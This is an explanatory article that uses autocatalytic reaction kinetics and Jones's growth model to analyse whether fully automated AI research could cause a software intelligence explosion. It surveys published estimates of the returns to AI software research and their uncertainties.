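Heat can add a stronger feedback. The reaction warms the mixture, and reaction rates rise steeply with temperature. In a standard simplified model that David Frank-Kamenetskii developed in the 1930s, the temperature rise θ, in suitable units, follows dθ/dt = e^θ if no heat escapes. By Osgood's test θ blows up, and starting from θ = 0 it does so after one time unit. The equation ignores fuel consumption, so it describes only the start of ignition well.

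### When the fuel runs out

In a closed vessel, each new molecule of A uses up one molecule of E. If K is the total of A and E, the fraction that is still E is 1 − x/K, which is the braking factor from the saturation equation. The table compares three reaction orders. In each, A starts at 1% of K and initially grows at a proportional rate of about 1 per time unit.

| Feedback order | Time to reach 10% of K | Time from 10% to 90% |
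|---|---|---|
| ½ | 4.5 | 29.8 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

All three replicators approach the same final level. A higher order makes the rise much more sudden but doesn't add any food. The peptide rings grow this way in practice, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as they use up the smaller molecules they are made from.

If there are also losses, the amount of food can decide whether growth starts at all. *Synthetic Biology for Terraformation Lessons from Mars, Earth, and the Microbiome* gives a model of two species that help each other replicate, each present in the amount x:

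dx/dt = Γx²(1 − 2x/K) − δx.

Here Γ is the replication rate and δ is the loss rate. The gain per individual reaches its maximum, ΓK/8, when x is K/4. If that maximum is less than δ, losses exceed gains at every level, and the pair dies out however many individuals it starts with.

A constant inflow of food does not restore runaway growth. Chemists can supply food to a replicator in a flow reactor, where fresh solution enters while the mixture drains out. Gagrani, Wang and colleagues note that the replicator disappears unless it grows faster than the flow dilutes it. If it survives, the inflow limits its quantity.

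Which replicators survive in such a reactor still depends on the order. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry consider two replicators that compete for the same food. At order ½ both survive, even if one is ten times as efficient and ends up a hundred times as common. At order 1 the more efficient replicator displaces the other. At order 2 the winner is the replicator with the higher efficiency multiplied by starting amount, so one that is half as efficient wins if it starts out more than twice as common.

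### An analogy with AI research

Applying these ideas to AI research is an analogy, not a finding of the chemists. Blanco and González (2026) give it some support in *Optimization of Kinetic-Stoichiometric Growth Bounds over Autocatalytic Subnetworks*, where they say that production economies and innovation systems share the mathematical structure of these reaction networks.

For a developer with a fixed stock of compute and a finished model, compute corresponds to the food in an autocatalytic reaction, and starting another copy of an AI researcher corresponds to replication. The developer can quickly fill its inference chips with copies, but after that, copying alone can't increase their number, however capable the model is.

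A better algorithm can raise this limit. If an improvement halves the compute each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, and all of them can use the new algorithm. Like a catalyst in a hypercycle, the improvement is not used up and speeds up further growth.

In symbols, let the number of AI researchers be S·C, where S is the software level and C is inference compute. Assume for the moment that each researcher raises S by a fixed percentage per year, whatever level it has reached. Then

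dS/dt = c·(S·C)·S = c·C·S²,

where c is a constant. One factor of S is there because better software allows more researchers to run. The other is there because each discovery multiplies the existing efficiency instead of adding a fixed amount to it. With C fixed, the order is 2, as in the hypercycle.

If the benefit of each discovery had to be divided among all the copies of an AI researcher, as molecules are diluted in a growing cell, the number of researchers would cancel and leave dS/dt = c·S, which is exponential growth. But an algorithm's benefit isn't diluted, because every chip can run it at once. This is arguably the best reason to take growth of order above 1 seriously for software, even though cells full of nonlinear reactions grow only at order 1.

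AI researchers who pursue the same idea or wait for experimental compute are also roughly like von Kiedrowski's paired templates. They add to the number of workers without adding as much to progress. The duplication exponent, λ, is then below 1, which lowers the order. Better coordination might raise the order again, much as stirring did for the peptide fibres, even if the individual AI researchers were no more capable.

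The comparison with a chain reaction is less helpful because a chain reaction's threshold separates growth from decay. Software has few losses that would cause decay, so the threshold that matters for AI research separates accelerating progress from slowing progress. A laboratory could be well past the point where each improvement helps to produce others and still have an order below 1.

Food is also an imperfect model of compute, because a molecule of fuel burns only once, while the same chip can later run a better model. A chemist can calculate the final amount of a replicator in a closed vessel from the ingredients, but nobody knows the greatest efficiency that software could reach on a given stock of chips. Researchers also can't run an equivalent of the peptide experiment, which would mean starting otherwise identical laboratories at different software levels and comparing their progress.

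The biggest difference is that a reaction uses up its fuel, which imposes a ceiling, while research does not use up ideas. But researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so the next improvement takes more work, and this lowers the feedback order. In the equation above, if every doubling of S doubles the work needed for the next percentage gain, one factor of S cancels and growth is exponential. If the work more than doubles, the growth rate falls, even though every copy of the AI still benefits from every discovery.

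## Returns to research and the threshold for a software-only explosion

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones built the growing difficulty of research into a model of economic growth. Applied to software, his equation is

dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1−β),

where R is research effort and a is a constant.

The duplication exponent, λ, measures how much faster research progresses when more researchers work at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

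Idea difficulty, β, measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. Dividing the equation by S gives the proportional growth rate, a·R^λ/S^β. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level halves the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0.5, each doubling cuts that growth by about 29%.

With a constant number of researchers, the feedback order is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth slows but never stops. Steady exponential growth requires ever more researchers, with R^λ rising as fast as S^β. Software then grows r times as fast as research effort, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. To keep software tripling every year, research effort has to grow about 2.5-fold a year if r is 1.2 and about fourfold if r is 0.8.

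Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but it lasts only if the supply of researchers keeps rising. According to Ord, Jones suggested that better technology had allowed the population to grow, which had kept technology growing exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues report that 1 − β is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that it is also below 1 in studies of AI algorithms.

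### The threshold under full automation

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute. Better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Jones's equation becomes

dS/dt = c·S^λ·S^(1−β) = c·S^(1+λ−β),

where c collects the constants. The feedback order is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r is greater than 1. GovAI derives the same condition, leaving aside any shortage of compute or data. In the earlier made-up example, the direct elasticity of 0.3 corresponds to β = 0.7. A labour elasticity of 0.6 then gives an r of 0.86, and one of 0.8 gives 1.14.

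Each doubling of S takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, by the earlier rule for doubling times. Here this factor equals 2^(β−λ). The table shows the length of each doubling in days, assuming λ = 1 and a first doubling of 100 days.

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 119 | 100 | 89 |
| 3rd | 141 | 100 | 79 |
| 4th | 168 | 100 | 71 |
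| 5th | 200 | 100 | 63 |
| 10th | 476 | 100 | 35 |
| First ten together | 2,461 | 1,000 | 628 |

With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take 917 days, so the model blows up after two and a half years. How sharply progress accelerates also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 94% as long as the one before instead of 89%, and the model blows up after almost five years.

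Growth can slow even when machines design better machines without any human help, though I. J. Good thought such machines would unquestionably bring about an explosion. In the r = 0.8 column, there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers after ten doublings as at the start, but the next percentage gain takes about 5,800 times as much work, so the growth rate has fallen to less than a fifth of its initial value.

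Growth can explode even when returns to research diminish. In the r = 1.2 column, ideas still get harder to find. After ten doublings, the next percentage gain takes about 320 times as much work, but there are 1,024 times as many researchers to do it, so the growth rate has more than tripled. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* says that sharply falling research productivity "would seem to severely undercut" forecasts of explosive growth. It also cites a reply by the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that returns to scale can still increase if the returns to producing ideas diminish slowly enough.

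### Eth and Davidson's argument

Whether r is above 1 for AI software is an empirical question. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that r is probably above 1. They consider AI that can carry out all of AI R&D, which they call ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation").

Soon after such AI exists, they argue, its developer could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, and progress would become much faster than today. GovAI roughly estimates how many. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model generates roughly 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a human researcher a day. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction and assumes that expert-level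 systems need no more compute to run than current ones.

To find out whether progress would then keep accelerating, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. In Jones's model, r equals the ratio of these growth rates when growth is steady. For example, if software doubles three times while the workforce doubles twice, r is 1.5. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than the workforce has grown, which would put r above 1.

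Eth and Davidson also consider two obstacles. Fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. However, better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both might speed up along with the rest of the research. They therefore think full automation could lead to dramatically more advanced AI within months, without additional chips.

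A more cautious Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the same ratio and concludes that returns high enough for hyperbolic growth are plausible and worth preparing for, but that the evidence is not conclusive. It also cites a survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence.

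### A simulation of the explosion's size

Even if r starts above 1, the acceleration may be too weak or too brief to matter much. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much progress the acceleration would bring by simulating software progress from the moment a developer fully automates AI research, with compute held constant.

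Research effort in the simulation is a combination of AI labour, L, and experimental compute, E:

R = L^α·E^(1−α).

L is proportional to S, but E is fixed, so doubling the software level no longer doubles research effort. The feedback order becomes 1 + αλ − β, and progress accelerates only if α·r is above 1. With the median assumptions of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, r is 2.4, but α·r is only 1.2 and the feedback order is 1.05.

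Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times, drawing three main parameters at random from wide ranges. They also vary αλ, which affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, between 0.15 and 0.6.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| α·r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency gain still possible | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁶ |

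The initial speed-up comes from replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each of whom thinks 30 times as fast. This multiplies labour by 900 but, at the median values, speeds up progress only about 15-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, because some work is duplicated and compute is fixed, and thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems may already have found the easier improvements.

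After the initial speed-up, α·r declines as software improves and reaches zero at an assumed ceiling. The table shows the estimated chances that software alone will bring a given amount of progress within a given time.

| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

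These are years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, half of which comes from software and half from compute in the simulation. Software alone therefore has to improve six times as fast as it has recently to produce three years' worth of progress in one year. An initial speed-up of 8 is enough even without further acceleration, provided that progress doesn't slow too soon.

At the median values, acceleration adds little. The second doubling takes 97% as long as the first, and α·r falls below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial jump in speed, and someone who doubts that r is above 1 could still accept a similar figure. But for ten years' worth of progress to happen in one year, software would have to improve 20 times as fast as it has recently. Forethought considers this plausible but unlikely, because returns would have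 to stay high for a long time and the ceiling would have to be far away.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has given good evidence that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he expects bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of research to slow the improvement. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. Better anglers don't change this, so he thinks replacing human researchers with AI won't stop ideas from getting harder to find.

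One of Jones's main examples is the computer chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteen-fold. In his model, these figures imply very high returns to research. Transistor counts doubled more than 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. This estimate counts all research spending, including equipment, and GovAI points out that the returns to labour alone would be lower. Still, research productivity can fall steeply in a field with an r far above 1.

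Thorstad also uses the chip figures against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Growth is hyperbolic if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and Thorstad objects that recalcitrance has risen for chips. But the eighteen-fold rise is in the effort per doubling. Later doublings added far more transistors than early ones, so the effort per additional transistor fell more than a hundred-thousandfold.

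Thorstad has a better argument about what the extra computing power achieves. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. Suppose that research ability also rises only with the logarithm of the software level. Then R is proportional to ln S, and the growth rate is proportional to (ln S)^λ/S^β. This rate eventually falls for any positive β, so there would be no explosion, however large r was.

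The reply is that better software can also increase the number of AI researchers. Even if doubling S did not make them cleverer, the same chips could run twice as many, so R would still be proportional to S. But this would be what Ord calls a labour explosion, which might not produce the vastly superhuman intelligence that Thorstad doubts.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers for relying on a single moment in history. Chalmers had pointed to how much more Alan Turing achieved in designing computers than an average person could have. Thorstad answers that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his example is little evidence of whether growth can continue. Estimates of r have a similar weakness, because they come from past software levels and may not hold after another millionfold improvement. GovAI accepts that r must eventually drop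 below 1 but says it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

Returns to research fall throughout Davidson and Houlden's simulation, but it still gives a 60% chance of three years' progress in one year. Thorstad's objections therefore weaken predictions of intelligence many orders of magnitude beyond the human level more than they weaken predictions of a few years of very fast progress.

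### Guesses in a formal model

Another complaint about the simulation is that its equations and probabilities make guesses look like measurements. The median for α·r, for example, began as an estimate of 1.4 from research on computer vision. Five adjustments, some largely guesswork, then took it up to 4 and back down to 1.2. Davidson and Houlden set the range from a third of this value to three times it, and spread the probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. The simulation's roughly 60% chance that progress will at first accelerate is just the share of that probability above 1. If the range ran from 0.2 to 1.8 instead, the chance would be 27%.

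The figures for the ceiling are even less certain. For example, Forethought estimates that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could yield a gain of "maybe 3-30X", but it gives no strong reason to rule out a gain of 300-fold or 3 million-fold.

Davidson and Houlden concede much of this. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously, and provide an online version where anyone can enter different numbers. Writing the model down is useful because explicit assumptions are easier to criticise than a vague prediction, but the percentages are still no better supported than the ranges used to calculate them. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weak data and misspecified models. They find suggestive but very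 uncertain evidence of increasing returns and recommend targeted experiments.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The derivation of the threshold assumes that each doubling of S doubles the number of researchers. This makes sense for improvements that reduce the compute needed to run a model. But a better training method may instead produce a more capable model, and it is unclear how many additional researchers the added capability is worth. Modellers often assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to S. GovAI calls this assumption potentially questionable, because even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

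If so, the usual threshold of r = 1 may understate the effect of capability gains. Suppose research effort is proportional to S^m instead of S. The feedback order is then 1 + mλ − β, and progress accelerates if m·r is above 1. With an r of 0.8, progress slows if m is 1 but accelerates if m is 1.5. However, if most improvements only make AI cheaper to run, the developer gets more copies of a researcher that may never have the necessary ideas. Each additional copy would then contribute less, which would lower λ and therefore r.

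Davidson and Houlden handle this by converting capability into copies. If a more capable model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count the improvement as one doubling of software. The method doesn't need a crowd of weak researchers to match a genius, only that each small gain in capability be worth a certain number of extra copies and that this exchange rate hold as the gains accumulate. Davidson and Houlden estimate from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity that training a model with twice the effective compute is worth about two doublings of the number of copies. That corresponds to an m of about 2, which makes an explosion considerably more likely. But neither kind of evidence includes researchers more capable than the best humans, so the exchange rate may be quite different above that level, where the simulation depends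 on it most.

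## Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers infer r from how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown, and they disagree about both rates.

### The growth-ratio method

Under steady growth in Jones's model, software grows r times as fast as research effort. With g_S for the growth rate of software and g_R for that of research effort, this gives

r = λ/β = g_S/g_R.

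The two growth rates give only the ratio of λ to β, so even a perfect estimate of r would not show how sharply progress accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the formula to language models. Growth rates here are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.1. For software they use the common estimate of a threefold yearly gain. For research effort they average the growth of human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers, weighting each by its share of research spending. Staff and chips have both roughly tripled each year, so the average is ln 3 however the company splits its money between them, as long as it spends little on AI researchers. The result is

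r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1,

which is exactly the threshold for acceleration under full automation.

The weights are based on the assumption that companies minimise their costs, which implies that an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whether it goes on salaries or chips. An input that takes two-thirds of the budget then has an elasticity of two-thirds. If a company misjudges its needs, its budget shares reflect its beliefs rather than the actual elasticities.

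The formula also requires steady growth. If g_S is rising at a proportional rate h, the correct expression is r = (g_S + h/β)/g_R, and the simple ratio is too low. With β at 0.5 and a growth rate that rises by 10% a year, Cunningham and colleagues' figures would give an r of 1.18 instead of 1. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. The acceleration was driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Capabilities also depend on compute, so the acceleration doesn't prove that software progress sped up, but it makes steady growth a doubtful assumption for recent years.

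### Chess engines and other software

The most detailed data come from chess. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains, including Stockfish, a leading chess program with open-source code. Whenever Stockfish's developers add an improvement, they estimate how much it raises the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The rating also rises with computing time, so the researchers could convert each improvement into an equivalent increase in compute. A change that raises the rating as much as doubling the computing time counts as one doubling of software efficiency. The researchers measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

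The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that r is above 1 is about 13%.

Stockfish's data track individual improvements, whereas most fields have only an average over several years. They also measure how well the program performs with a given amount of running time, which is close to the software level, S, in the model. But tests, as a research input, are closer to experimental compute than to researchers. The estimate therefore shows how progress responds to more testing, which may differ from how it responds to more people with ideas to test.

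Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming (a type of optimisation) and SAT solvers, which look for ways to make a logical formula true. They had only an average rate of improvement for each field. They started with a wide range of values for λ and β and worked out how fast software should have improved under each, given the growth in the number of people publishing in the field. They gave more weight to values that matched the actual rate. The median r was above 1 in all four fields, but they couldn't rule out a value below 1 in any of them. With only one rate per field, they couldn't check whether the model fitted, and they trusted the chess estimate more.

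Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same method in 2025, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that papers are a weak measure. Counting papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which are used in many language models and owe much to work on vision. The count also doesn't directly include the people who train models at AI companies.

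### Adjusted and pooled estimates

Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 for α·r in their simulation. They started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and made the five adjustments shown in the table.

| Reason for the adjustment | Running estimate |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training efficiency also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training | 4 |
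| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer gain access to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns decline by 2030 | 1.2 |

Whether the result is above 1 depends on individual steps. Without the first step, which counts a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of AI researchers, it would be about 0.6. The hardware step relies on an OpenAI estimate that efficiency at a fixed image-recognition task doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI had found a doubling every nine months. Leaving out the hardware step would raise the result to about 2.1. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both 0.6 and 2.1.

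Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the relevant measure is inference efficiency, because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The main input is an estimate of how fast the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen, based on the prices of openly available models after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Because this estimate covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the rest among three estimates of training efficiency. The weighted average growth rate is 0.92. Dividing it by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, gives an r of 1.07.

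The four rates in this average run from 0.09 to 1.17. Using only the lowest would give an r of 0.1, and only the highest, 1.4. The lowest rate includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale of compute, so it leaves out most of the progress that the other three include.

For comparison, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that r was about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho repeated the calculation and got 0.25. The transistor counts discussed earlier imply an r of roughly 5 for computer chips.

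| Source | Subject | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | 0.32 | – |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | – |
| Tadepalli | AI software, mainly inference | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, α·r | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
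| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | – | 1–4 |

The ranges are not directly comparable. Ho and Whitfill give 90% intervals, the ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's simulation are 95% intervals, and Davidson and Houlden chose theirs by judgement. The estimates are also not independent, because several use the same threefold yearly gain in software or the same research on computer vision. Their clustering around 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from the same number of independent estimates.

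Estimates of r for chips and for the whole economy differ partly because they measure different outputs. If researchers recorded the square of the software level instead of the level itself, each doubling of software would count as two doublings, and r would double even though the research had not changed. The threshold of 1 applies only if doubling the measured output also doubles the research labour that the same chips can supply. Transistor counts and economic productivity do not meet this condition, and training efficiency may not either.

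### How fast AI software improves

The threefold yearly gain comes from a 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues examined 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, which most later papers round to three. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2, mentioned earlier, averages a similar 2.5-fold a year.

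Ho, a co-author of several of these estimates, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Researchers mostly use two methods. In the first, they pick a level of capability and fit a line through the models that reach it with less and less training compute. In the second, they fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date, and attribute to software the improvement that compute doesn't explain.

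Both methods have too little data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top score on any benchmark, which makes long comparisons difficult. Fitting a line to a handful of models can also give absurd results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating this over a year would imply that software improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

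Errors in the statistical approach can be harder to notice. In a 2024 model, Ho assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill later objected that differences between laboratories might bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one ninth of the published rate.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
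| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2–50 |
| Same study, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2–400 |
| Same study, simple regression | 20-fold | 7–40 |
| Ho, February 2026, best guess | 10-fold | 2–50 |

The range in the first row is wider than the interval given above because it uses updated data. Ho's best guess, with an 80% interval, covers all training, including the post-training that turns a basic text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoning model. Most of the other figures largely miss post-training because companies publish little about how much compute it uses.

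MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher estimates, of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, for models released between 2023 and 2025. It measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. A developer that is catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model, and so match it with less compute. The leading developer has no stronger model to learn from, so its progress may be slower.

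The lower figures agree less than they appear to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the prices of open models. Epoch's figure concerns the compute used to train a model, while the price-based estimate concerns the cost of running one. These can improve at different rates, so one estimate can't confirm the other.

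Evidence from inside an AI laboratory suggests that software progress is rapid. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

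Such overestimates can hide software progress. If outsiders think a model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations when it took 10²⁶, they miss a fourfold gain in efficiency. However, overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not change the trend, so the estimated yearly gain is too low only if that factor has grown over time.

Kaplan's statement alone does not give a value for g_S. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute across the field has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Software would have to improve faster than that to contribute more than compute. If Anthropic's training compute has grown more slowly, a smaller software gain would be enough.

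Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. More compute and better software both reduce it, so calculating g_S from the loss curve would require knowing how much compute was used for each point. The curve also excludes gains from reinforcement learning, which may be a large part of recent progress.

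If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a sixfold gain in software raises r from 1 to 1.6, and a tenfold gain raises it to 2.1. But both growth rates should cover the same period. Combining the rapid software progress of the reasoning-model era with an older estimate of research growth would overstate r if research effort has also been growing faster. Tadepalli acknowledges such a mismatch between the staff figures, which start in late 2022, and the main efficiency estimate, which covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

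### What counts as research effort

The simplest measure of effort is the number of employees. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of about 0.85. Combined with a threefold annual gain in software, this gives an r of 1.3. But headcount includes people who do no research, and part of a company's growth comes from hiring researchers who already worked on AI elsewhere.

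Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year, according to Tadepalli. Using this figure instead raises r to 5.3. The broader count makes sense to the extent that companies learn from each other and from universities, but less so if most useful discoveries come from a few laboratories with enough compute to test them. The right growth rate presumably lies between the two.

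Researchers also have to decide whether to count experimental compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew 3.7-fold a year, a rate of 1.3, and that compute took about two-thirds of research spending. The weighted growth of research effort is then

g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15.

Including compute as a research input lowers r, because compute grew faster than staff. It also makes the condition for acceleration harder to meet, because α·r must be above 1 when experimental compute is fixed, and labour's share, α, is only one-third here. The table shows the results for different rates of software progress.

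| Yearly efficiency gain | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute | α·r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The rows span Ho's 80% interval. If compute played no part in research, progress would accelerate in every row but the first. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stops growing, only the last row is above the threshold for acceleration, and software would have to improve about 30-fold a year to reach that threshold. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumption that labour accounts for half, a ninefold improvement a year would be enough.

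These figures assume that a doubling of efficiency is worth one doubling of AI researchers. If it is worth two, as Davidson and Houlden think, the values in the last column double and a sixfold gain is just enough. Assumptions about compute and the value of capability therefore matter about as much as the disputed rate of software progress.

AI labour now makes these returns harder to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their estimate because they don't know what share of research spending goes to such inference, and they think it is probably still low.

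Even a small share could noticeably lower the ratio. If coding inference averaged 5% of research spending over those six months, and staff and other compute kept tripling each year, research effort would have grown more than a third faster than in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. If software still improved threefold a year, the ratio would fall from 1 to about 0.73.

A company could also estimate the growth of its research effort by subtracting growth in the prices it pays from growth in its total spending. This avoids counting each input separately, but no existing price index suits AI research, where compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish their yearly research spending and their own price index. They also ask for separate figures on researchers, experimental compute and inference.

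### Better data or better algorithms

A tenfold yearly gain would make the software of DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what is called algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter and rewrite their data, generate synthetic examples and pay specialist firms for more. One such firm, Surge AI, had over a billion dollars in revenue.

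Training a model on a stronger model's outputs can greatly reduce the compute it needs. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took about 3% as much compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute that went into the larger model, so it measures how much compute a developer needs to copy an existing capability and gives little indication of how much it takes to create a new one.

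Millidge's argument may not account for all of the progress. Ho points out that some studies try to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs, and still find very rapid gains. He concludes that better data matter a great deal but is not convinced that they explain all of the gains.

How this affects r depends on who produces the data. Suppose half of software's growth rate comes from data that companies buy from human specialists, whose work is not counted as research effort. The research staff and compute that are counted then produce only the other half, and Cunningham and colleagues' r falls from 1 to 0.5. If automated researchers could not replace those specialists, the lower figure would be the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion.

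However, AI systems may well be able to replace them. AI systems can already filter data and generate problems, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they could help design better environments for reinforcement learning. Data work would then be another form of research effort that grows with the software level, and its past growth would belong in the denominator. Nobody can make that correction yet, because there are hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data. Some past gains may also be impossible to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues regard filtering pretraining data as a one-time boost, in which case past growth would overstate what further research can achieve.

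### From past research to automated research

AI research staff and compute grew together in the past, so even perfect historical data would not show what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of compute. If both inputs tripled every year while software also tripled, r would be 1 whatever share α of research effort came from labour. But α·r would be 0.9 if labour's share were nine-tenths and 0.1 if it were one-tenth. Progress on fixed compute would slow down far more in the second case, even though the historical growth rates would be the same in both.

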